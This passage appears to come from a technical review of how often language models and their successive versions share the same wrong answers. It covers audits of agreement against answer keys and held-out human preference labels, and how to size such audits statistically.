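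Zhang and colleagues also tested how to correct a stable error. In a simulated search for the best of many possible experiments, the model had settled on the wrong region in all 19 runs they analysed. Giving it ten true observations from random locations corrected none of the runs, while five from around the overlooked region corrected all 19, and one from there corrected 13.

They found the same with the marked cars. Training on correctly labeled pictures of other objects with the square cut the share of predictions that changed when the square was added from 33.5% to about 10%. Training on the same pictures without the square cut it only to about 25%. In both experiments, the researchers already knew which error the model had learned and could choose evidence that contradicted it.

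## Audits of how often models share the same wrong answer

When nobody has planted a fault in a model, researchers can count how often a second labeller repeats the first one's mistakes on questions with an answer key. These audits involve no training and estimate *q* directly.

A second labeller repeats a mistake if it also gets the item wrong and then gives the same wrong answer, so

q = P(second is wrong | first is wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both are wrong)

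Many published figures cover only the last factor, the share of joint failures in which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose that share is 90%. If the second model fails on 90% of the first one's mistakes, *q*, the share of those mistakes it repeats exactly, is 0.81. If it fails on only 30% of them, *q* is 0.27. When a question has only two possible answers, the last factor is always 1 because there is only one wrong answer to give.

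### Repeated runs of one model

The largest audit of within-version agreement is Ding's (2026) *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course ran three OpenAI models on the GPQA Diamond science questions and on AIME competition problems. They drew 50 answers to each question, for a total of 265,000.

On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement was little reason to trust it.

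The table gives the GPQA results for each model. The two middle columns, calculated from the published rates, correspond to *r* and *q*, but with "at least 80% of samples match" in place of "the second version agrees".

| Model | Majority answer right | High agreement when right | High agreement when wrong | Right, given high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 63% | 42% | 50% |
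| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 76% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 73% | 39% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 83% | 71% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models, but its agreement was the least informative. Ding suggests that training after pretraining may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, though Ding did not test this.

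Agreement was still weakly related to correctness in every comparison, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The correlation was always higher on AIME than on GPQA. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary more.

Many of the confident mistakes recurred under different prompts. Two or three participants usually ran each question, using prompts they wrote themselves. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question.

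Some of the agreement was on the letter of the option rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini's majority choice had the same content in every order on only 35% of them, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. A model can choose "C" almost every time and still switch to a different answer when the options move. Shuffling the options between samples would reduce this kind of agreement.

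GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, but a small test of newer models, with only ten samples per question, gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, 20% were wrong.

Wrong answers can coincide even when there are thousands to choose from. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six vision-language models to follow a spiral line and list the eight coloured dots on it in order. There are 40,320 possible orders. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, the rate at which they gave the same wrong order ranged from 41.7% for Kimi-K3 to 74.3% for GLM-4.6V.

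The models often mistakenly jumped from one turn of the spiral to the next turn out. A jump at a given place leads to a particular wrong order, so far fewer wrong answers are likely than are possible.

Combining these figures with the models' published accuracy and run-to-run consistency gives a *q* of about 0.34 for Kimi-K3 and 0.73 for GLM-4.6V. GLM-4.6V was right on about a third of the images. When two of its runs gave the same sequence, that sequence was wrong about 60% of the time.

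### A second call or a second model

*From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) compared a second call to the same model with a call to a different model. In each of 260 tasks, the models had to click on the right element of a screenshot. Two clicks counted as agreeing if they were no farther apart than 1.5% of the image's longer side.

GPT-6.1 missed 23 targets. A second call to GPT-6.1 disagreed with the first on 4 of them (17%), while Gemini 3.8 disagreed on 14 (61%). The table gives the results for all three models checked this way. The values of *r* are calculated from the published rates.

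| Model | Checker | Right clicks confirmed (*r*) | Wrong clicks repeated (*q*) | Agreed clicks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | itself | 97% | 83% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 | 90% | 39% | 96.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | itself | 97% | 64% | 87.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 | 89% | 29% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 | itself | 97% | 73% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 | Sonnet 5.5 | 90% | 48% | 83.3% |

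Gemini 3.8 missed 27% of its clicks, compared with 9% for GPT-6.1, but it was still the better check on GPT-6.1's clicks because it made different mistakes.

Gemini 3.8 also raised more false alarms, disagreeing with 23 of GPT-6.1's correct clicks, compared with 7 for a second GPT-6.1 call. Part of Gemini's advantage came from flagging more items. At settings where both checks flagged about 7% of the tasks, Gemini caught 9 of the 23 errors and the second GPT-6.1 call caught 6.

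Asking a model to review its own work can be worse than asking it to start again. When models edited their own lists of the elements on a screen, they confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate. In other words, *r* was close to *q*, and the review gave no net improvement. (It did help two of the three models on a set of photographs, which Shi and colleagues could not explain.)

### Successive releases and close relatives

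Two releases of a model may share only part of their history, unlike two runs of one model, which have identical weights. The Llama pair mentioned earlier, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, gave matching wrong answers 97% of the time. Each multiple-choice question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. The average for all pairs of the 71 models on that leaderboard was 60%.

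*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also estimates which factors make two models' errors overlap more. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, overlap averaged 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture added another 7.6.

On the first leaderboard, a shared developer added only 2.2 points to the predicted overlap between two models' mistakes, and accuracy mattered more. More accurate models make more similar mistakes: for two models from different developers, the predicted overlap rises from 60% if both have average accuracy to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

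Developer names also don't reliably show how closely two models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked weaknesses across several generations of GPT and Mistral models. The system writes new questions, establishes the answers with tools such as web search and code, and then writes more questions related to the ones the model got wrong. Finally, it groups similar failures.

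Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2, the error rate on these questions fell from 75% to 29%, and the number of failure groups fell from 16 to 5. Some groups contained failures from several generations, which suggests that some weaknesses persist despite extensive retraining between releases. Others contained failures from only one version, such as GPT-5.2's mistakes on a narrow topic in spectroscopy.

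These results are weak evidence about agreement because the system writes different questions for each model, and two similar failures need not involve the same wrong answer. They therefore don't provide a value for *q*. The number of groups should also fall when there are fewer failures to group. A direct measurement would require testing both versions on the same items, as Yan and colleagues did with their ImageNet classifiers.

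### Tempting wrong answers

The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true. Suppose that among models that get a question wrong, 70% choose one option, 20% another and 10% the third. Two unrelated models that both get it wrong will then match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. An overlap of 60% is unremarkable against this baseline.

Chance correction rescales the observed overlap so that 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete overlap:

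κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For an observed overlap of 0.60, κ is 0.40 with a baseline of 0.33 but only 0.13 with a baseline of 0.54.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer each question five times. For each pair of models, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 to estimate a baseline for how often two wrong answers to a given question would match anyway. They also included cases in which only one of the two models was wrong, because the other model's correct answer exposes the mistake.

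The chance-corrected figure helps determine whether two models are more alike than models in general. Someone deciding whether to trust a label needs the uncorrected figure, because Bayes' theorem uses *q* whatever its cause. A wrong option that every model tends to choose weakens an agreement filter as much as copying does, so agreement can be weak evidence even when κ is zero.

For self-training, it could be useful to compare how often a model (M2) repeats the mistakes of its predecessor (M1) with how often comparable outside models do. If M2 repeats 80% of M1's mistakes and the outside models repeat 50%, the 50% probably reflects causes of error common to all of them, and the other 30 percentage points are a rough estimate of the overlap due to M2's relationship with M1.

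### Unrelated models

Ding compared GPT-4.1's majority answers with those of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both missed, and the same wrong option as Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12.

The expected overlap was between 27% and 38%, so the first two results are unlikely to be chance, but the third could be. This baseline accounts for each model's general preference for certain letters, but not for an option that is tempting on one question. Tempting options may therefore explain the excess, rather than any deeper similarity between the companies' models.

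Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 four-option questions to 15 models from a dozen developers. They report that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It is unclear from the description whether this is the rate at which pairs of models agreed or the share of models that chose the most popular wrong option. The second measure would be higher by construction, and under it a question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

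The effect on voting is clearer. Choosing the most common answer among the 15 models gave the right answer on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is too strong, because the vote did much better than the 15 models' average accuracy of 74.6%. But correlated errors removed most of the possible gain, since a majority of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time if they had erred independently.

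They also found that models agreed most with models of similar ability, rather than with models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their measure also counts agreement on right answers. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right so often that they would have agreed on at least 77% of the questions even if they had never made the same mistake.

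### How much correlation matters

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the overlap that follows from the models' error rates from the overlap due to correlation. They study models that judge whether claims are true. If two models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

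FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is what correlation adds.

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors on these claims is ρ = 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both models. Choosing a less similar second model, with ρ = 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. But if that model is also less accurate and accepts 25% of false claims, the overlap is 9.5%, which eliminates almost all the benefit.

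Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs of models accept the same false claims, using 15 open models from five families. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to judge the claims. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate of joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

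Some of this was an accident of the sample, because two families had only one model each and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, the reduction was 0.9 points with the first type of probe and zero with the second. On average, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes, so *q* was around 0.6.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to prove, without an answer key, that models share some errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both must share an error.

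In the example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs. In 6 of those they also accept the true claim, and the check certifies these contradictions. In the other 4, both models accept only the false claim, which looks exactly like agreement on the truth.

The models' written answers were biased towards "yes", which makes contradictions more common. After removing this bias, Gorbett and colleagues could certify 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

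Someone could apply the same test to preference labels by asking each version whether A beats B and whether B beats A. It would expose versions that favour whichever answer comes first. Like the earlier test for circular preferences, it would miss a consistent preference for longer answers.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these rates are accurate only if the answer key is right. Where the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error.

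Some benchmark questions are flawed. Ding notes that some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, including one where the answer key is B and all four models compared chose D. Among the hardest questions in the Colombian law benchmark, Manrique and colleagues found one with an answer option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". Two other questions depend on a document that the prompt didn't include, and another concerns a court ruling issued after the models' training data ends.

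Errors in the answer key can't plausibly explain the main result of Ding's audit. GPT-4.1's high-agreement wrong answers made up 37% of all its GPQA results. Even if the key were wrong for 5% of all results, and GPT-4.1 had given the true answer with high agreement in each of those cases, the error rate among its high-agreement answers would fall only from 48% to 42%.

Errors in the answer key can inflate measured overlap more for very accurate models, because they make up a larger share of those models' apparent mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and two strong models both give the true answer to all of them. Both models are also truly wrong on another 2%, where they give the same answer 60% of the time. Their measured overlap would then be 80% instead of 60%. This could partly explain the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors, although nobody has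 shown that it does.

The best evidence that faulty answer keys are not the main cause of shared errors comes from tests whose keys are almost certainly right. Hong and colleagues used a program to draw spirals of dots, so the correct order was known, and people listed the dots correctly at least 98.6% of the time. The models still repeated their own wrong sequences. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the errors in models' written answers was 0.28 on a set of simple, carefully checked statements and 0.24 on the set with the noisiest labels. If faulty keys were the main cause, the correlation should be much higher on the noisiest set.

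Reviewing only the questions on which models unanimously contradict an answer key would find the errors that lower the models' scores but miss those that raise them, where the models and the key share a mistake. Anyone correcting a key should therefore also review a random sample, which would reveal both kinds of error.

### An older version or a different model

The screenshot experiment gives good reason to check a model with a different model rather than with itself. An older version of the same model should be a better check than the model itself but a worse one than a different model, depending on how much the later training changed it. If the newer version is the older one after a single light round of DPO on the older one's own labels, comparing the two may be little better than running the newer version twice.

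Crossing families brought only a small benefit in Gorbett and colleagues' study, which shows that choosing a model from a different family is not enough. The outside model also has to be accurate and make different mistakes from the model it checks. The study doesn't show that an older version would do as well as an outside model. Its models ranged from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and two members of a family can differ far more than M1 and M2 do.

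GPT-6.1, an outside model, was the best of the three models at finding objects in crowded images, and the two weaker models found few of the objects it consistently missed. When GPT-6.1 missed an object in all three of its attempts at an image, a single call to either of the other models found it at most 9% of the time on three of the four image sets, and 18% to 26% of the time on the fourth, which contained document pages.

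How developers combine the models' answers also matters. On 600 further clicking tasks, a vote among GPT-6.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 missed 12.3% of targets, hardly better than the 12.7% for a vote among three calls to GPT-6.1. The miss rate fell to 9.3% when Shi and colleagues had a model score the three candidate clicks and compare them where they disagreed. The other models had often supplied the right click, but the vote didn't select it.

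Tieman and Markou choose groups of models without labels from the task. They compare models' responses to unrelated, open-ended prompts by measuring how much better two responses compress together than apart, after adjusting for their length and characters. Pairs whose responses had less structure in common by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups.

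## Tests against held-out human judgments

People's own choices are the only standard for checking preference labels, so finding out how often versions agree on a wrong preference requires comparing their labels with held-out human judgments.

### Votes plus memory

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, build agreement over time into the label itself. The researchers, at the Chinese company Baidu, fine-tuned open Qwen3 models to write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. Whenever training reaches a pair of answers, the model judges it eight times. With −1 for "the first answer is better" and +1 for "the second answer is better", the label is

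new label = sign(average of current verdicts + average of past labels)

In the paper's example, the current verdicts average −0.2, slightly favouring the first answer, but the past labels average 0.5. The sum is 0.3, so the label is +1, against the current majority. If the sum is exactly zero, the label is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair. Otherwise, each verdict scores 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Matching verdicts get a small bonus if their critiques closely resemble the others.

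This rule gives the past a lot of weight. Suppose a pair's first label is +1. On the next visit, the past average is +1, so even eight verdicts for the first answer only bring the sum to zero, and the second label can't contradict the first. The label can reverse on the third visit at the earliest, and only if all eight verdicts on the second visit and at least seven of the eight on the third favor the first answer. Training makes only four passes through the data, so a wrong first label is very likely to stay.

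The pseudo-labels matched human preference labels 80.25% of the time at the start, 87.31% after 160 steps and 91.50% after 320. Corrections to earlier labels can't explain this rise, because at 64 pairs per step the model was still on its second pass at step 320, too early for any label to be reversed. The model may have given better first labels to the pairs it reached later, or doubtful labels may have fallen to zero and been left out of the count. Liang and colleagues don't specify which pairs the figures cover or how zeros were treated.

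The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on five benchmarks for reward models. The benchmark in the last column is a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers.

| Training | Average of five benchmarks | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 63.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 72.5% | 65.4% |
| Majority votes only (TTRL) | 71.7% | 65.0% |
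| ConsistRM | 73.5% | 67.7% |
| ConsistRM without past labels | 70.4% | 63.1% |
| ConsistRM without current verdicts | 72.3% | 64.1% |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 72.2% | 64.8% |

Removing the past labels lowered the score by 3.2 points and left the model slightly worse than before training, while removing the current verdicts lowered it by only 1.2. If the variant without current verdicts works as described, each pair keeps its first label permanently, because no new labels enter the average. Shafayat and colleagues also found that frozen labels did about as well as fresh ones. The past labels may therefore help mainly by keeping the targets stable, whether or not a repeated label is more likely to be right.

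About 9.5% of the labels late in training were wrong, according to the paper's text (the accuracy at step 320 implies 8.5%). When Liang and colleagues removed the wrong labels and retrained, the benchmark average fell from 73.5% to 73.3%. This suggests the errors did little harm to the average score. But removing a wrong label also removes its pair from training, and that pair may be one of the harder ones. Correcting the labels would have been a better test.

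The experiment also used human labels to select its training data. The researchers took a public set of human comparisons and removed every pair on which all eight of the untrained model's verdicts matched the human label. The model's unanimous verdicts on the remaining pairs therefore all contradicted the human label. A developer without human labels couldn't build this training set, and nobody could use it to study how agreement relates to correctness without restoring the removed pairs.

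Liang and colleagues report accuracy for all labels together, so it's unclear whether labels that many successive model versions had all agreed on were more accurate than the rest. They also didn't test whether the remaining errors had become harder to reverse, although the labelling rule gives good reason to expect that they had.

### Human agreement from round to round

Yuan and colleagues compared each version of their self-rewarding judge with the same held-out human rankings, using several measures. The first column shows results for the model before training on grading examples.

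| Measure | Before | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the human order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts with every answer in the human order | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Top-scored answers that people also ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

M3 ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly but got the whole order right for only 14.3% of prompts. The second figure is oddly low, since the prompts had fewer than three answers on average. The likely reason is that M3 often gave two answers the same score. A tie always makes the full order wrong, but the pairwise figure may leave tied pairs out.

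The test was also small, with 541 examples and an average of 2.85 ranked answers per prompt. If each example is one answer, there were about 190 prompts and 500 pairs, and the gain from M1 to M3 is about 15 pairs.

A later experiment found no lasting gain. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated self-rewarding training for four rounds with the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added a rule that favoured shorter answers when scores were close.

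| Round | Agreement with human rankings | Agreement with GPT-4 | Length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 63.2% | 61.7% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 63.0% | 55.2% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 64.1% | 54.9% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 61.1% | 34.9% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 64.4% | 35.5% |

Between the first round and the fourth, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose by nine points, while its agreement with people fell slightly. Someone who checked the judge only against GPT-4 would have concluded that it had improved. However, GPT-4 compared the model's own answers, while the human rankings covered answers from elsewhere, and the paper suggests that the judge drifted away from those answers. With about 190 prompts, some of the fall could also be due to chance.

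The paper's own method, in which the model also evaluates its own judgments, reached 66.6% agreement with people after two rounds but fell to 63.0% after four. Meanwhile, the model became strongly biased toward high scores. When it compared two judgments of the same answer, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. CREAM's ranking accuracy also never exceeded about 70%.

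### Checking consistency against oncologists

In *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), 13 cancer doctors read the records of 121 lung cancer patients and traced each patient's path through the US treatment guidelines. Eight model configurations did the same task ten times per patient. The best configuration matched the doctors' choice of treatment for 36% of patients, and the worst for 11%.

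The researchers then estimated these scores without the doctors' labels. If about nine in ten of a model's runs gave the same treatment, they took that treatment as the right answer. They counted the model as wrong on all other patients, so its estimated score was essentially the share of patients on whom it was consistent. The estimated scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the scores based on the doctors' labels, and a typical error of 8 percentage points.

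That result is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the eight configurations were GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning. Seven of the eight scored between 30% and 36%, with standard errors of about four points, so their true order is uncertain. A model can also be consistent about as often as it is right even if its consistent answers are wrong.

For most models, accuracy rose with consistency. The correlation averaged 0.68, but for DeepSeek-R1 it was only 0.13. Unell and colleagues also trained a classifier on some of the doctors' labels to predict from consistency whether a recommendation was right. Given one right and one wrong recommendation, it scored the right one higher about 80% of the time, and agreement across models was the strongest signal. When the classifier used only DeepSeek-R1's own signals to judge that model's recommendations, the figure was 58%, compared with 50%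 for guessing. Agreement was informative for some models and nearly useless for DeepSeek-R1, and the doctors' labels were needed to discover this difference.

The doctors didn't always agree either. Two of them independently labelled 11 of the cases and agreed on seven. Of the four disputes, two were about whether the patient's care had followed the guidelines, one came from an assumption about the patient's history, and one came from a mistake in staging the cancer.

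### Agreed and split labels

The most direct test would report human agreement separately for labels on which successive versions agree and labels on which they differ. Few such studies exist, if any. Zhou and colleagues came close, but both of their judges came from the same model version.

*CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) reports the closest test, though it compares five passes of one model rather than successive versions. LongCat-2.0, a large open model, labelled each of 4.2 million training examples five times for whether the response did what the user asked. All five labels agreed on 96% of examples. People who couldn't see the model's labels then labelled 450 examples.

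| LongCat-2.0's votes | Share of all examples | Examples checked | Majority label matches the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five: "complied" | 94.75% | 150 | 97.3% |
| Split | 3.97% | 150 | 63% |
| All five: "did not comply" | 1.28% | 150 | 86.7% |

(The 63% is calculated from the published totals.) Agreement was clearly informative here, but the unanimous errors still matter. Human annotators found that four of the 150 responses they judged from the top row hadn't complied. At that rate, the row's four million examples would include about 107,000 mistakes, more than twice the number of non-compliant responses that the model correctly and unanimously identified. Four cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the true number could plausibly be between 40,000 and 270,000. Glass and Miron therefore decline to estimate how many the model missed.

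### How far people agree

When a model's label differs from a human's, the human label may be the wrong one. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) cites studies in which annotators agreed on only 60% to 75% of preference pairs, and reports 74% agreement among its own annotators. If two annotators each err independently on a share *h* of pairs, they disagree on 2*h*(1 − *h*) of them, so disagreement on 25% of pairs implies an error rate of about 15%, and disagreement on 40% implies about 28%. Quan's inference that at least 25% of the labels are noise is therefore too pessimistic.

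This calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer. Often one person prefers a brief answer and another a thorough one, and neither is wrong. People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in only 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when their initial preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. Removing careless annotators may not help much, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varies gradually from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators.

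How much people agree depends heavily on the task. The nine raters' scores in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967, so differences in taste can hardly explain a judge's disagreement with them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites human agreement of 81% on one set of chat answers and 66% on Chatbot Arena. ConsistRM matches Arena votes 67.7% of the time, about as often as two people agree there.

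Agreement between models is a poor guide to how clear the answers are. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two AI judges comparing research ideas agreed 82% of the time, while two people agreed 44% of the time. Many of the differences between people and the AI judges involved ties rather than opposite choices. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found that agreement beyond chance was about three times as high between two companies' models as between two human annotators. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an AI judge marked passages in Hausa stories three times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between its runs was 0.82, but its overlap with the passages people marked was 0.08, or 0.20 with credit for partial matches.

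Tests can allow for human disagreement by holding out a person as well as the model. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares an AI judge with a panel of people, then compares a held-out person with the rest of the panel in the same way. It makes both comparisons separately for items on which people mostly agree and items they dispute. GPT-4 Turbo had appeared to outperform people on disputed summaries of computer code, but the human-only comparison produced the same apparent advantage. The split matters because AI judges do best where people agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of items, and the AI judge's performance closely followed the level of human agreement.

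### Auditing the labels on which versions agree

A developer can measure the error rate among agreed labels directly, with a fairly small audit:

1. Have both versions label the same pairs, and draw 200 at random from those on which they agree.
2. Mix in a random sample of pairs on which they differ, so that annotators can't guess which kind they are looking at.
3. Show annotators the prompt and the two answers in random order, without either version's label.
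4. Have three people judge each pair independently, and let them answer "no clear difference".
5. Report how often the human majority contradicts the agreed label, with an interval, along with the share of pairs with no clear difference and the rate at which the annotators agreed.

As with answer keys, reviewing only the suspicious labels would miss shared errors, so the draw has to be random.

If a share *p* of *n* audited labels are wrong, the usual 95% margin is

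margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 pairs and 19 errors, *p* is 9.5% and the margin is 4.1 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between about 5% and 14%.

| Pairs audited | Margin when 9.5% are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8.1 points |
| 100 | 5.7 points |
| 200 | 4.1 points |
| 400 | 2.9 points |
| 800 | 2.0 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. Audits of 200 pairs can't track small changes between rounds, because the difference between two separate audits has a margin of almost six points. Even if the annotators find no errors in 200 pairs, the true error rate could still be 1.5%.

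Having experts label even 200 items can be expensive. Unell and colleagues paid $500 an hour for doctors who took 46.5 minutes per case, or about $390 per label. At that rate, one doctor's opinion on 200 cases would cost about $78,000. Ordinary preference pairs take less time and expertise to label.

Human error widens the margin further. If the agreed labels are wrong on a share *e* of pairs and the human labels on a share *h*, and the errors are independent, then

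observed mismatch = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)h

If *e* is 9.5% and each pair has one annotator, who errs 15% of the time, the measured mismatch will be about 22%, more than double the true error rate. The developer can solve the equation for *e*, but the margin of error grows to about eight percentage points. With a majority vote of three such annotators, their combined error rate *h* falls to 6%, the mismatch to 14% and the corrected margin to between five and six points. The correction fails if people and models share a bias. For example, if both favour long answers, some wrong labels will be counted as right.

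Developers can also use the pairs on which the versions differ to estimate *r* and *q*. Suppose the versions agree on 90% of pairs, 9.5% of those shared labels are wrong, and each version is right on half of the remaining pairs. Each version is then right on 86.5% of all pairs, and the newer version repeats 94% of the older one's correct labels and 63% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the agreed labels raises accuracy from 86.5% to 90.5% but discards a tenth of the data.

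A random sample may contain too few examples of a particular bias. To test for a preference for length, the developer could draw extra pairs on which both versions chose the longer answer, then weight the results by how common such pairs are. Glass and Miron did this with their rare "did not comply" labels, which made up a third of the audit but only 1.28% of the data. Without reweighting, the model's agreement with people on unanimous labels would have appeared to be 92.0% instead of 97.2%.

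To test for entrenchment, the developer has to keep the audited pairs out of training and have each later version label them again, which identifies the stable errors. To test whether these errors have also become harder to reverse, the developer could train copies of an early and a late version on human labels for similar pairs and compare how many examples each copy needs to correct them. Nineteen errors would be too few for this comparison, but an audit of 800 pairs with the same error rate would give about 76.
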